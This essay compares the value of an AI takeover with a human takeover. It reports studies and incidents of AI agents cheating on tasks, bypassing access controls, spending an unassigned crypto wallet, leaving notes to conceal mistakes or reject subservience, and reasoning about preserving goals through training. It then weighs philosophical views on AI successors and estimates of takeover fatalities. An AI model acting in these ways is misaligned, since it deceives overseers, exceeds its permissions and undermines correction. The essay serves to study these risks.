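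By 2026 there was plenty of evidence of what happens when the scoring is faulty. In *reward hacking*, an AI exploits a loophole to get a high score without doing the task properly. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI safety and security testing startup Gray Swan, measures how often agents do this on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives more of the tracker's results, including 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

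These rates vary too much between models for "today's AIs" to be described as having a single character. The worst model cheated nearly eighty times as often as the best, and models from the same company differed greatly. This fits Davidson's guess that AI values vary widely, and it means that a lot depends on which company's AI takes over. The rates don't show whether AIs are more honest than people, because there is no human rate for the same tasks.

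The UK's AI Security Institute set models hacking exercises with explicit rules. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) reports that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat. The rates ranged from 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, according to 茄子 (2026), *最新安全评估报告*. One exercise was impossible because of a set-up mistake, and the model working on it ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems.

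When the researchers asked models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. Some models may have misunderstood the rules, and AISI does not assume that they meant to deceive anyone. More capable models did not clearly cheat more or less than others, so AISI thinks training methods matter a great deal. This mildly supports Davidson's view that developers can shape an AI's character if they try.

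The 19 incidents OpenAI had described by mid-October 2026 give a better idea of how agents reason when they break rules. In one case from Forlini (2026), *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, an agent got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital data, after asking itself several times whether this was ethical. In another, a model used a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it. It questioned whether it had permission, then reasoned that the wallet's details were public and the money was "effectively abandoned". People often make excuses like this, and someone plotting a coup might not have much better reasons.

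Some of the incidents look more like hostility to control. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, describes a training run in which an unreleased version of OpenAI's Astra model wrote notes telling its future self to feel "no obligation to be subservient". This happened 27 times. An earlier model left itself notes about concealing mistakes, including "Be transparent only if asked". OpenAI chooses which incidents to publish, so they don't show how common such behaviour is. But they are clear counterexamples to the claim that training only rewards models for being nice. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, thinks OpenAI's scoring programs probably rewarded cheating whenever they failed to notice it.

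An AI's conduct can also depend on how the AIs around it behave. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. When agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Of those who saw a teammate get away with cheating, 94 percent cheated too. When agents moved on to new problems, 70 percent of those who had earlier seen cheating succeed cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those who had seen an empty record.

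In Davidson's curves, each AI has one fixed set of values, but a takeover would probably involve a huge number of agents working together. If those agents readily copy one another, testing a single agent could make the group look much better than it is. People conform too, and armies and political parties have relied on that conformity to commit atrocities.

### From cheating to bad values

None of these models tried to torture anyone or seize a country. Cheating and dodging controls are mainly failures of corrigibility, and if Davidson's correction is right, they are much weaker evidence of what an AI would do with the world after taking power. An agent that steals test money to finish a task might still want people to flourish.

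How much they tell us depends on the correlation ρ, and some evidence suggests it is not small. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that petty cheating warns of what a model would do with more at stake. According to InternetUA, Anthropic found in August 2026 that models which learned to cheat during training later developed more serious misalignment. If one fault in training damages both an AI's restraint and its values, an AI that takes over is more likely to have bad values.

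Suppose this evidence lowers the mean for AI systems from 0.6 to 0.5 and raises the correlation from 0.3 to 0.6, while the share taking over stays the same. The average value for AI systems that seize power then falls from 0.39 to 0.09, about the same as the 0.10 for people on the narrow curve when values alone decide who seizes power. Modest changes to the assumptions are therefore enough to eliminate Davidson's margin in favour of AI.

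There is also new evidence on the radical reply, which held that a capable AI would behave well in training whatever it wanted. To do that, the AI has to think about how its actions will affect its training. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for scheming, found that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 occasionally considered, without prompting, whether a bad action now might make similar actions more likely in future models. Their best guess is that the habit grew out of the model's efforts to work out what would earn reward during reinforcement learning, the kind of training Davidson was worried about.

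In their examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman warn that an AI with bad goals could use the same reasoning to keep those goals. So an AI might keep decent values through a lot of automated training, or keep terrible ones by hiding them, and its developers might see the same good behaviour in both cases.

### Worlds where alignment barely fails

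Most of the discussion compares a typical human ruler with a typical AI ruler. One LessWrong commenter argued that someone deciding whether to work on alignment should compare the average world in which humans control advanced AI with the average world in which AI is in control. Another narrowed the comparison to worlds where alignment barely failed and worlds where it barely succeeded, because a little extra alignment work makes a difference only when alignment would otherwise have narrowly failed. An AI that takes over when alignment barely fails is more likely to have kept some human values.

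The first calculation shows how large this effect could be. The AI systems that take over have an average value of −0.08, but the ones that slightly better training would have stopped are just below the cutoff, at almost 0.2. If preventing such a takeover meant that the average human usurper, at 0.10, took power instead, alignment work would have made things worse. That is an extreme assumption, because when alignment barely succeeds, an elected government or a company subject to the law might be in control, and no one need seize power. Someone else in the discussion pointed out that alignment work could also improve the values of AI systems that take over anyway.

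Several replies suggested that the real disagreement is about how hard alignment is. In the optimistic case, good training mostly works, and an AI that takes over is probably flawed but recognisably decent, and few would-be dictators would be better. In the pessimistic case, the goals of any AI capable of taking over are close to random and the future under it is worth about zero, so even a mediocre human ruler, at 0.10, would be preferable. The cheating and the incidents of 2026 should move people somewhat towards the pessimistic case, but not all the way, because the best models misbehave very rarely. If alignment is easy, an AI takeover would also be less likely as well as less bad, and more of the remaining danger would come from people whose AI does exactly as they ask.

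## Could a future run by unaligned AI still be worth having?

If a future run by unaligned AI is worth nothing, almost any human ruler would be better, except one cruel enough to make the future worse than an empty universe. But some philosophers and AI researchers think that AI systems with their own goals might fill the universe with lives well worth living. If that future were worth 0.3, the mediocre ruler, at 0.10, would be much worse.

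An AI-run future could be good because the AIs themselves have good lives, which probably requires them to be conscious. It could also be good because of what they do with their power, such as creating other beings who live well. Either could happen without the other.

### Christiano's good successors

Paul Christiano begins *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018) by doubting that we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do. Many people feel that we should, since AIs are unlikely to want anything as dull as paperclips, but Christiano suspects that these people are picturing AI systems as children. He thinks corporations are just as good a comparison, and imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximising profit, or some leftover version of profit that no longer serves anyone. That might have moral value, but it isn't obvious.

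Christiano also distinguishes between whether an AI can suffer, in which case we should treat it well, and whether fulfilling its goals would be good. These are easy to confuse, but we might owe an AI kindness without having any reason to let it control the future. He worries that developers will learn to make AI systems seem sympathetic, so that a PepsiCo-like AI appears more human than humans do and anyone who objects to it looks like a monster.

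Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if we create AI systems that deserve moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both losing control of them and mistreating them. This also matters for human takeover, because a ruler would depend on a huge AI workforce. Those systems could far outnumber the human subjects, and if they are conscious, how they fare might decide most of the regime's value.

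Christiano calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10 percent chance of extinction and a 90 percent chance of aligned AI. If a future with aligned AI is worth A and extinction is worth zero, a good successor has to produce a future worth at least 0.9A. If A is 0.4, the figure used earlier for a future without a takeover, the minimum is 0.36. A future run by an AI could be worth much less than that and still be better than one run by most dictators.

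Christiano's argument that a future run by some unaligned AIs could be worth having begins with the golden rule. He would be uncomfortable if the people of Earth cheated the people of Alpha Centauri, and he likens an unaligned AI to an alien civilisation that we have all the power over only because we got here first. He would find this argument extremely compelling if we thought the AI came from the same range of possible civilisations as ours.

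To make the two sides symmetrical, Christiano imagines a way of building AI that he admits is "completely insane". We would simulate a planet like Earth until evolution produced a civilisation slightly less mature than our own, then show its inhabitants the real world and let them run it. They would live on computers, so they could think much faster than we do and an ecological disaster wouldn't kill them. If every civilisation did this, each would give up its home and get a new one in somebody else's universe. He thinks that would be much better for everyone than each civilisation accepting a 10 percent risk of extinction.

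Selfish civilisations could exploit the arrangement by accepting another world while keeping their own. The simulators would therefore test whether the simulated people would hand over control rather than risk extinction, and release only those who would. If one civilisation in ten passes, the search takes ten times as many resources. Even a civilisation that cares nothing for strangers has some reason to be generous, because it can't tell whether it is itself being simulated and tested.

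A LessWrong commenter objected that the test might be about as hard as alignment. The simulators have to predict how aliens would treat a third civilisation, which would be making its own predictions, and they can't simulate the whole process. Christiano thought they could learn a lot by rerunning evolution and watching many groups make the relevant choices, but he agreed that building AI this way would be impractical.

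Even if the test worked, the argument would support very few takeovers. It favours AI systems that people choose to trust after learning that the systems would do the same for others. An AI that hides its goals and seizes control acts like the selfish civilisation by taking a world that nobody offered it. If the AI faced retraining and so never had the chance to be generous, that might excuse it, but it wouldn't show that the AI would have passed the test.

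Christiano was very unsure, but when he forced himself to guess, he estimated that AI systems flourishing on their own terms would recover 25 percent of the expected value that we lose by building unaligned AI. He said that more thought could move the figure to zero or above 90 percent. He still strongly preferred aligned AI, because it lets us keep thinking before we do anything irreversible. After a human takeover, however, only the ruler can still reflect and choose, so this argument for alignment is much weaker when the AI is aligned to a usurper.

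### Barnett's case that alignment might make no difference

In a 2024 essay on the EA Forum, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett pointed out that if AI wiped us out, it would leave behind an AI civilisation, whereas an asteroid would leave nothing. The usual total utilitarian argument against extinction assumes that extinction would leave the universe empty. But total utilitarians care about total wellbeing, regardless of whose it is, so they have no basic reason to prefer human goals to an AI's. Barnett concluded that, on this view, the value of alignment work is plausibly roughly neutral.

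Barnett considers two ways alignment might still matter to a total utilitarian. The first is that aligned AIs might be more likely to be conscious. He doubts this, because consciousness has arguably evolved several times. Octopuses and humans both seem to have it, yet their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. Leading theories also explain consciousness by how a mind processes information. Global workspace theory, for example, holds that we are conscious of whatever information our brain makes available to many of its parts at once, and a machine could presumably share information this way whatever its goals were. Barnett imagines conscious AIs that enjoy making paperclips. Their goal looks pointless to us, as does another person's wish for a luxury watch, but the satisfaction would be real in both cases.

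Aligned AIs might be more likely than unaligned ones to create happy beings on purpose, because some humans want that. Barnett thinks too few do. He argues that people mostly bring other conscious creatures into existence to use them, as with farm animals, and that they like to keep nature as it is. An AI that cared less about nature might build on protected land and run vast numbers of happy digital minds there. Barnett also expects AI systems to learn human moral concepts from their training text, so their values wouldn't be random and might even be more utilitarian than ours, which he considers arguably a low bar.

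Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, replied that evolution had to fit learning and acting into one brain, and pain and pleasure may be how it did so. Developers train most AI with a separate procedure that adjusts the network, and the network never receives its score as something it could feel. Shah gave something like this a 20 percent chance of being right but stressed that he had made the number up, so it is a poor basis for confidence either way. If AI systems turn out not to be conscious, Barnett's paperclip makers could not be happy, and an AI-run future could have value only if the AIs chose to create conscious beings.

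However, AI consciousness alone is not a reason to prefer AI takeover to dictatorship. Barnett expects economic efficiency to mostly determine whether AI workers are conscious if humans stay in charge, and much the same pressures would apply in an AI civilisation. A dictator's data centres would presumably use similar machines, so learning that AI is conscious should change how good we think both outcomes would be.

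Barnett also considers alignment clearly good for people who value the human species for its own sake, because humans want to survive, but he rejects their view as a bias in favour of one species. For those who care mainly about people alive now, he again considers alignment clearly good, since an unaligned AI might kill those people, though he thinks long delays to AI could do them more harm than good.

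Barnett compares unaligned AI with humanity as a whole. A coup would put one person or a few in charge, and they would probably be worse than average. So if he is right that unaligned AI is about as good as ordinary human control, an AI takeover might be better than a human one. But his essay considers the kind of AI that developers would build by default. An AI that takes over has also gone through a selection process, so it may also be worse than the AI he considers.

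### Greenblatt on making value deliberately

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought Barnett had overlooked the main source of value. Barnett had written mainly about economic life, in which beings work, consume and satisfy their preferences. Greenblatt expects nearly all the value of a good future, by utilitarian standards, to come from people who set out to create it. A computer designed to run the best possible lives would produce far more wellbeing than one designed for accounting that happens to be conscious.

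Suppose that a share *s* of all computing power goes to creating good lives on purpose and produces 100 units of value for each unit of computing, while everything else produces 1. The total is

V = 100s + (1 − s).

If humans devote 10 percent to this purpose, V is 10.9. If an AI civilisation devotes nothing to it, V is 1. If the AIs enjoyed their ordinary lives five times as much as we would, their V would rise to 5, which is still less than half the human total. They would overtake the humans only if humans devoted less than about 4 percent to this purpose. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Greenblatt gives little weight to the fact that few people are utilitarians.

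Greenblatt also thinks a minority could buy a large share. If 90 percent of people, weighted by wealth, want status, they may spend their money on land on Earth or the best-looking stars. The other 10 percent could then buy most of the computing power cheaply. He adds that very rich people already give large parts of their fortunes to what they describe as altruism.

Barnett answered that happiness counts equally whether someone creates it for themselves or for others. If an AI uses its computing power to give itself intense pleasure, a total utilitarian should value that pleasure as much as if a philanthropist had paid for it. He also pointed out that aligned AI might lead to a small, extremely rich human population, which could be worse than a much larger population of poorer AIs. Greenblatt thought that selfish beings would have little reason to create many others, so there would be far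 fewer of them. He also suspected that current training gives AIs preferences about outcomes in the world more than about their own experiences.

Greenblatt seems right that deliberate effort could matter enormously, and Barnett's point about selfish happiness doesn't remove that advantage unless the selfish beings are also very numerous. But neither could establish how many AIs would make the effort. Shah offered a simple model in which people could build a million different value systems from ordinary moral concepts, and humans hold a thousand of them, including Shah's. In a human-run future, his values have a weight of one in a thousand. If an AI's values are a random draw from the same million, the expected weight of his values is one in a million.

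Barnett thinks this would also be a reason to fear our grandchildren, because we don't know what they will value either. He points out that utilitarianism hardly existed as a movement 500 years ago. He thinks the wish to create good experiences is simple enough for many kinds of mind to arrive at it. Shah replied that he does worry somewhat about future generations, but shares much more with them than with an AI. He thinks some humans became utilitarians partly because humans feel pleasure and pain and have empathy, which an AI may lack.

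Part of the disagreement was about what "unaligned" means. Barnett stressed that developers put strong pressure on AI systems to be kind. Shah answered that if the pressure worked, he would call the result fairly successful alignment. If an AI seizes power, that pressure has failed in at least one important way, so the AI is less likely to resemble the one Barnett had in mind.

Greenblatt's argument is also about humanity at large. Under a dictator there may be no altruistic tenth to buy the computing power, because one person owns all of it. If the ruler has a 10 percent chance of being someone who would use everything to create good lives, the expected total is again 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1 = 10.9, but with a 90 percent chance of getting only 1. People who seize power probably have less than a 10 percent chance of being that altruistic, and at 1 percent the expected total falls to 1.99. So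 the advantage Greenblatt gives humans is strongest when nobody has taken over.

### Would other people's values be any better?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that advanced AI could destroy humanity, thinks a future without detailed inheritance from human morals "will contain almost nothing of worth". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this view in *An Even Deeper Atheism*. Yudkowsky argues that value is fragile because it has several parts and losing one can ruin everything. For example, a civilisation that never got bored might replay a single perfect experience for ever, and one without conscious beings would have nobody to enjoy its achievements.

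The usual explanation is that similar value systems agree only about familiar cases. Giving to charity, for example, is good according to almost every moral view. But if someone rearranged the whole universe to be as good as possible according to one view, the result might be terrible or meaningless according to another.

Carlsmith asks why Yudkowsky's standard should apply only to AI. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with endlessly repeated bliss, or with wonderful lives in a simulation. By that standard, they would destroy nearly all value. Two utilitarians with slightly different definitions of pleasure might each consider the other's ideal universe almost worthless. Taken to its limit, the reasoning implies that you should trust nobody but yourself, and only as you are now, since reading a book might change your values.

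He doesn't accept that conclusion, and thinks plenty of people would do far better than a paperclip maximiser. But the argument is a problem for anyone who prefers human takeover simply because AI values would be different from ours. If small differences in values ruin the future, then a human dictator's future is probably also worth close to zero to everyone but the dictator, and the two takeovers are almost equally bad. But if a future shaped by very different values can still be good, an AI that learned from human writing might also do fairly well.

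One could hold that human values differ little enough from one another for the future to still be worth having, while AI values would differ too much. This view is coherent, and our shared biology gives it some support, but it needs an argument for how much difference is too much. Carlsmith notes that one popular argument, that humans would end up agreeing if they reflected, is a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet properly defended.

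The economist Robin Hanson accuses people who worry about AI risk of treating AIs as a hated out-group. He expects AIs to be fairly humanlike, because people will build them to fill human roles, and he expects our descendants to differ from us far more than we like to think. In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, Carlsmith finds the claim about humanlike AIs under-argued. An AI could do a human job without human values, and laws might not protect us once AIs held most of the hard power. He takes the claim about our descendants more seriously. But if their values would horrify us even after full reflection, that seems to be a reason to worry about them as well as AI, since it would lower the value of an ordinary human future without raising the value of an AI takeover.

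Carlsmith suspects that much of the trouble comes from imagining anyone as dictator of the universe. People with very different values live together today because none of them has that much power. This objection applies whether a few people or an AI takes over. Many competing AIs wouldn't necessarily be good for us either, since a world of AIs that want staples, thumbtacks and paperclips may still contain nothing we care about.

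### Worthy successors

Some people would welcome replacement by AI. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, considers succession to AI inevitable and says we should not resist it, according to Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*. In Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), he says our understanding and consciousness "can go on without meat humans". In the same article, Yoshua Bengio calls this playing dice with humanity's future and says he thinks it should be a crime.

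Even if succession were inevitable, that wouldn't make it good. Sutton's hope also depends on the successors having both understanding and consciousness, and an automated PepsiCo might understand things without being conscious. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that successionist ideas spread because AI risk is painful to think about, and seeing our replacement as heroic or inevitable is more comfortable. That is a reason to be suspicious of the ideas' popularity, but it doesn't answer the arguments for them.

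Bentham's Bulldog (2026), a pseudonymous philosophy blogger, makes a more careful case for handing over in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*. The post argues that we should eventually give most important decisions to AIs that think hard about ethics and change their minds for good reasons. It compares three futures. The best is optimised for the correct moral view, if there is one. A future built on a compromise between reasonable views would have less than a tenth of the value of the best, and a future that follows no particular moral aim would have less than a hundredth. Humans who stayed in control would probably get this last kind of future.

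These guesses depend on value being very concentrated in the best uses of resources. Bentham's Bulldog supports that assumption by pointing to disagreements in population ethics. A total utilitarian might think a critical-level theorist's ideal future is worth about 1 percent of the best possible one, and the critical-level theorist might think the total utilitarian's ideal is actively bad. Humans are unlikely to settle such questions and act on the answers, but wise AIs might.

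Bentham's Bulldog thinks it would be extremely bad to give a misaligned AI control, and wants strong evidence of alignment before any handover, along with philosophical ability, stable preferences and a good record on lower-stakes decisions. Still, the argument makes human control look less valuable than people usually assume. In principle, a dictator who handed control to reflective AIs could do better than a democracy that refused to. But people who seize power seem unlikely to give it away, particularly to an AI that might disagree with them.

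Other people think that only a recognisably human future would be good. At a symposium on creating a "Worthy Successor" to humanity, the former US congressman Brad Carson said AI should be a tool for human flourishing, according to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) objects that even optimistic visions of life after advanced AI leave people little room for self-determination. That objection also applies to human takeover, since almost everyone would lose self-determination under a permanent dictator.

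A human ruler might not keep the future recognisable either. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, points out that many people who reject replacement by AI still want posthumans to replace us, as long as the posthumans are transformed versions of people, such as people who have merged with machines or uploaded their minds to computers. A ruler with superintelligent help could do the same and, after enough changes, be as strange to us as an AI. Someone who objects to AI rule because an AI isn't human would need to decide how much of the original person has to remain for a ruler to count as human.

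### What an AI takeover would score

Suppose again that a future without a takeover is worth 0.4. The positions then imply very different values for a future run by unaligned AI:

| Position | Value of an AI-run future |
| --- | --- |
| Only a future that closely inherits human values is good | About 0 |
| Greenblatt's objection, if AIs create no good lives on purpose and the invented figures hold | About 0.04 |
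| Christiano's guess in 2018 | 0.10, but possibly 0 or above 0.36 |
| Barnett's total utilitarian assessment | About 0.4, with great uncertainty |
| Successionism like Sutton's | 0.4 or more |

The second figure is 0.4 × 1/10.9. Christiano's is a quarter of 0.4, assuming the future would otherwise be worth nothing. Sutton gives no number, but he presumably thinks little would be lost, since he wouldn't resist succession.

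A future run by unaligned AI may be worse than human extinction alone, even if the AI creates no suffering. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that if aliens would otherwise have settled part of the universe, an AI that spreads everywhere and creates nothing of value would be much worse than a nuclear war that killed only humans. A human ruler who wanted every galaxy could do the same damage.

Barnett's view can affect the ranking even if we aren't sure he is right. If an AI-run future has probability *p* of being as good as an ordinary human one, valued here at 0.4, and is otherwise worth nothing, its expected value is 0.4p. To match a human ruler whose future is worth 0.1, *p* has to be 25 percent. To match one whose future is worth 0.3, it has to be 75 percent, which is hard to justify for an AI that has already deceived its developers and seized power. If the ruler were vindictive enough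 to make the future worse than an empty universe, the AI would be the better outcome even if *p* were zero, provided it caused no great suffering itself.

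## What would each outcome mean for people alive now?

An AI civilisation might fill the galaxy with happy minds and kill everyone on Earth in the process. On a person-affecting view, the happiness of minds that would otherwise never have existed does nothing to make up for those deaths. On this view, how bad a takeover would be depends on how many of the roughly eight billion people alive now would survive it and how they would live afterwards.

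### How many people would an AI takeover kill?

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if AI took over, about half of living people would die in expectation and human extinction would be about 25 percent likely. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. His broad definition of death includes changing someone without their consent into an extremely different person, and copying someone's mind onto a computer if they would object on reflection.

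If the AI has all the power and no reason to keep anyone alive, Greenblatt thinks everyone would die, probably as a side effect of industrial growth that boiled the oceans or used up the biosphere. But sparing people would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month and take well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach, so even a very slight wish to keep humans alive might be enough to save them. The AI might have picked up that wish in training, or it might expect to meet aliens who would give it something in return for our survival.

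Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps an 85 percent chance of at least this slight motivation, and a 20 percent chance that it wouldn't be enough. The AI might be too impatient to accept any delay, or it might never get round to such a tiny priority. Several AIs might also be racing one another, so that none could afford to slow down. The chance that slight care exists and suffices is then 0.85 × 0.8, or about 70 percent. He raises this a little because some AIs might care more than slightly and others might not want to expand quickly. He also considers two other causes of death:

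| Cause | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Industrial expansion | A large share of people in about 25% of takeovers | 15% |
| An AI that wants to kill people or remake them | Many people in about 8% of takeovers | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if industry does not cause extinction | About 25% of people in expectation | 5% |

Together these make extinction about 25 percent likely. In the other 75 percent of cases, about 35 percent of people die, so the expected share of people who die is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or roughly half. Deaths in the takeover itself depend a lot on how strong the AI is. An AI that might lose could release a pandemic to improve its chances, while a much stronger one could win without killing many people and might find human allies useful for a while.

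One reader of the notes put the chance that the AI would care about people even a little at no more than 10 to 15 percent, arguing that developers who could make an AI care about actual people would probably have prevented the takeover as well. Almost all the optimism in Greenblatt's estimate comes from his first step, where he guesses 85 percent for that chance. Replacing 85 percent with 15 leaves only a 12 percent chance that slight care saves us, so industry alone would kill most people in nearly nine out of ten takeovers.

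An AI that cares slightly about humanity also might not leave us even a slight share of resources. Suppose it values each galaxy it controls at 1 and the survival of humanity at *h*, and that sparing us would mean giving up one galaxy out of a billion. It spares us only if *h* is greater than 1. If *h* is 0.5, the AI prefers a universe with humans to an otherwise identical one without them, but it still kills everyone. Although the galaxy is only a billionth of its wealth, the AI values it twice as much as our survival.

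Greenblatt means a different kind of caring, in which the AI will give up a small fraction of its resources however rich it becomes. People often care about each other in this way. Few would wipe out an inhabited planet to gain an extra galaxy, even if they could do a great deal of good with the galaxy. It is hard to say whether AIs would care like this. Both objections suggest that his estimate of deaths is too low.

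He thinks the exact figure matters little for what anyone should do, since an AI takeover would ruin most of the long-run future whether 25 or 90 percent of people died. That is reasonable for someone whose main concern is the long run. On a person-affecting view, the figure does matter, because the difference between 25 and 90 percent is more than five billion lives.

### What would a ruler do with people nobody needs?

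A human ruler needs a habitable planet, which is a good reason not to boil the oceans, and nearly every ruler cares about at least a few other people. The largest cause of death in Greenblatt's table is therefore much less of a threat after a human takeover. Fighting could still kill a great many people, especially if a coup led to civil war or drew in other countries, and hatred is a greater danger in a person than in an AI.

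The ruler could also afford to be generous. If AI made the world economy a hundred times larger, one percent of its output would give everyone today's average income. But this argument has the same weakness as Greenblatt's argument that generosity would take little of an AI's resources. A ruler who could easily feed everyone might still prefer to spend the money on something else.

Like Kulveit and colleagues, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine worry in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments will neglect people whose work they no longer need. The evidence for this from countries that depend on oil or minerals is mixed.

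Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and both had autocrats who had ruled since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010, down from 263, and a small group around the president kept most of the wealth.

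A ruler who doesn't depend on taxes can still treat people well, as in Oman. But Eibl and Hertog think autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this threat would survive advanced AI, which could detect plots early and put down uprisings with cheap drones. Norway shared its oil wealth without any such threat, but it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. A human takeover would destroy the democratic institutions that made this possible.

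Equatorial Guinea is therefore the more worrying precedent, though even there infant mortality more than halved. People can survive a ruler's neglect if they can farm, trade with one another and look after their children. Neglect would be much more dangerous if the ruler's machines took over the land and energy people needed to do this.

Rulers sometimes kill people rather than just neglect them. *Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) models when one side in a conflict would massacre the other. It predicts that mass killings are most likely where natural resources bring in a lot of money, society is polarised, institutions constrain how that money is shared and workers produce little. The paper's data on countries and ethnic groups support the role of oil, gas and diamonds. Advanced AI would take two of these conditions to an extreme by making its owner enormously rich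 and human labour nearly worthless. But a ruler with complete control would not have to share anything, so they would gain less from killing people who might claim a share. The danger is probably greatest before control is complete, when the population can still fight back. Greenblatt also expects a weak AI to kill the most people at that stage.

Even the Khmer Rouge, one of the deadliest regimes relative to population, killed perhaps a fifth to a quarter of Cambodians, though it needed the survivors to grow rice. As an illustration with invented numbers, if a ruler with obedient AI had a 10 percent chance of killing nearly everyone, and 10 percent of people would die otherwise, the expected share of deaths would be 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19 percent. That is well below Greenblatt's figure of half.

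How the survivors live matters too. Let the rest of an average life today be worth 1 and death be worth 0. If survivors of the AI takeover lived as well as people do now, that outcome would be worth 0.5 per person. Human takeover would be better if the ruler's subjects had lives at least 62 percent as good as people's lives now, since 0.81 × 0.62 is about 0.5. A generous ruler with advanced medicine could give them far better lives than that, but a neglectful one might not reach 62 percent.

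We can therefore say with moderate confidence that, on person-affecting views, human takeover is less bad than AI takeover. The ranking would change if AIs turned out to care reliably about existing people, or if the typical person who seized power were genocidal or made many people's lives worse than death.

### What the survivors would lose

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes "power over" from "power to". "Power over" someone is roughly the ability to make them do things they otherwise wouldn't. "Power to" is the capacity to do a wide range of things, such as finding food, making friends or building a worthwhile life. A researcher who cures cancer gains "power to" without taking any from others, and gives patients more of it. So a ruler or an AI could become vastly more capable without making anyone else less capable, as long as it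 left them enough resources.

Bales describes three ways people could lose power. *Domination* means that someone has illegitimate power over them. A basketball coach has power over players who have agreed to the training, but doesn't dominate them. *Incapacitation* means that people can no longer build good lives for themselves, and *disenfranchisement* means that humans lose their influence over how civilisation develops.

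A dictator's whims still count as human influence in Bales's sense, so a human takeover would not disenfranchise humanity as a species. That distinction would matter little to almost everyone alive, because they would lose their say under either a dictator or an AI. They might not take much comfort in the dictator being human. The distinction would matter more to someone who wants humanity to shape its own future, even through a single person.

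An AI might also have less reason than a human ruler to interfere with people's daily lives. Bales argues that an AI gains from controlling people only in a "Goldilocks zone", where it is strong enough to overpower them but still needs their work or has to guard against their resistance. An AI more powerful than that could ignore them. It might still take the resources they live on, particularly if its goals covered vast distances and long periods. Or it might leave people most of Earth and use the rest of the galaxy itself, in which case they could run their own lives but would have no say in the larger civilisation.

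A person may want power over others for its own sake. Some rulers value admiration, obedience and religious conformity even when they don't need people's labour, and obedient AI would make it easy to demand these from everyone. People might not survive an AI takeover, but those who did could therefore have more day-to-day freedom than the subjects of a vain or devout dictator.

### Why a kind master still wrongs people

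In the republican tradition of political philosophy, which goes back to ancient Rome, a ruler can make people unfree without ever interfering with them. Philip Pettit (2026) explains in *Domination and Subordination* that Romans considered a slave unfree however much latitude the master allowed. Someone dominates you if they have the power to interfere more or less at will in your choices, whether or not they use it. Domination makes you unfree as a person when it extends to the basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house and managing your own affairs.

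Pettit's example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking about politics but chooses not to at election time. The worker can speak, but only because the employer permits it. *Digital Domination* (2025) quotes an earlier passage in which Pettit compares a person's options to doors. Open doors aren't enough for freedom if a doorkeeper could shut them at will. A permanent ruler with a loyal AI army could shut any door in the world. The ruler might give everyone a house, a generous income and complete freedom of speech, but could take it all back at any time.

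Pettit's test for enough freedom is whether people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. The ruler's subjects would always have good reason for both. The wrong is the ruler's power over them, not how they feel about it, so it affects even those who never notice it.

Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies the same reasoning to an AI that wishes us well, since the pets of kind owners are still pets. Such an AI might ask what we wanted and listen carefully, but we would remain free only if we could stop it when it failed to convince us. If it is much more intelligent than we are, we presumably couldn't. A human ruler who relies on an AI has a similar problem. Unless the AI really cannot disobey, the ruler stays in power only while it remains loyal, so the ruler may be subject to the AI even while ruling everyone else.

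In *Freedom, AI and God* (2024), Morgan Luck replies that Sparrow's argument would also make it bad for a perfectly good God to exist, which many people would find hard to accept. Parents dominate their children too, and caring for children properly may require it. Luck imagines a future humanity so corrupted by luxury that it decides to attack every alien civilisation that might become a rival. An AI able to stop this would dominate us, but it would be better than one that had to let it happen. Luck concludes that we should want as much freedom as possible while leaving room for someone to intervene for the right reasons.

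Luck's examples show that domination can sometimes be worth accepting, but they do little to excuse a takeover. Someone who plotted a coup, or an AI that deceived its developers, is unlikely to use unlimited power only when it is right to do so. Luck isn't confident that even a friendly AI would use it that way.

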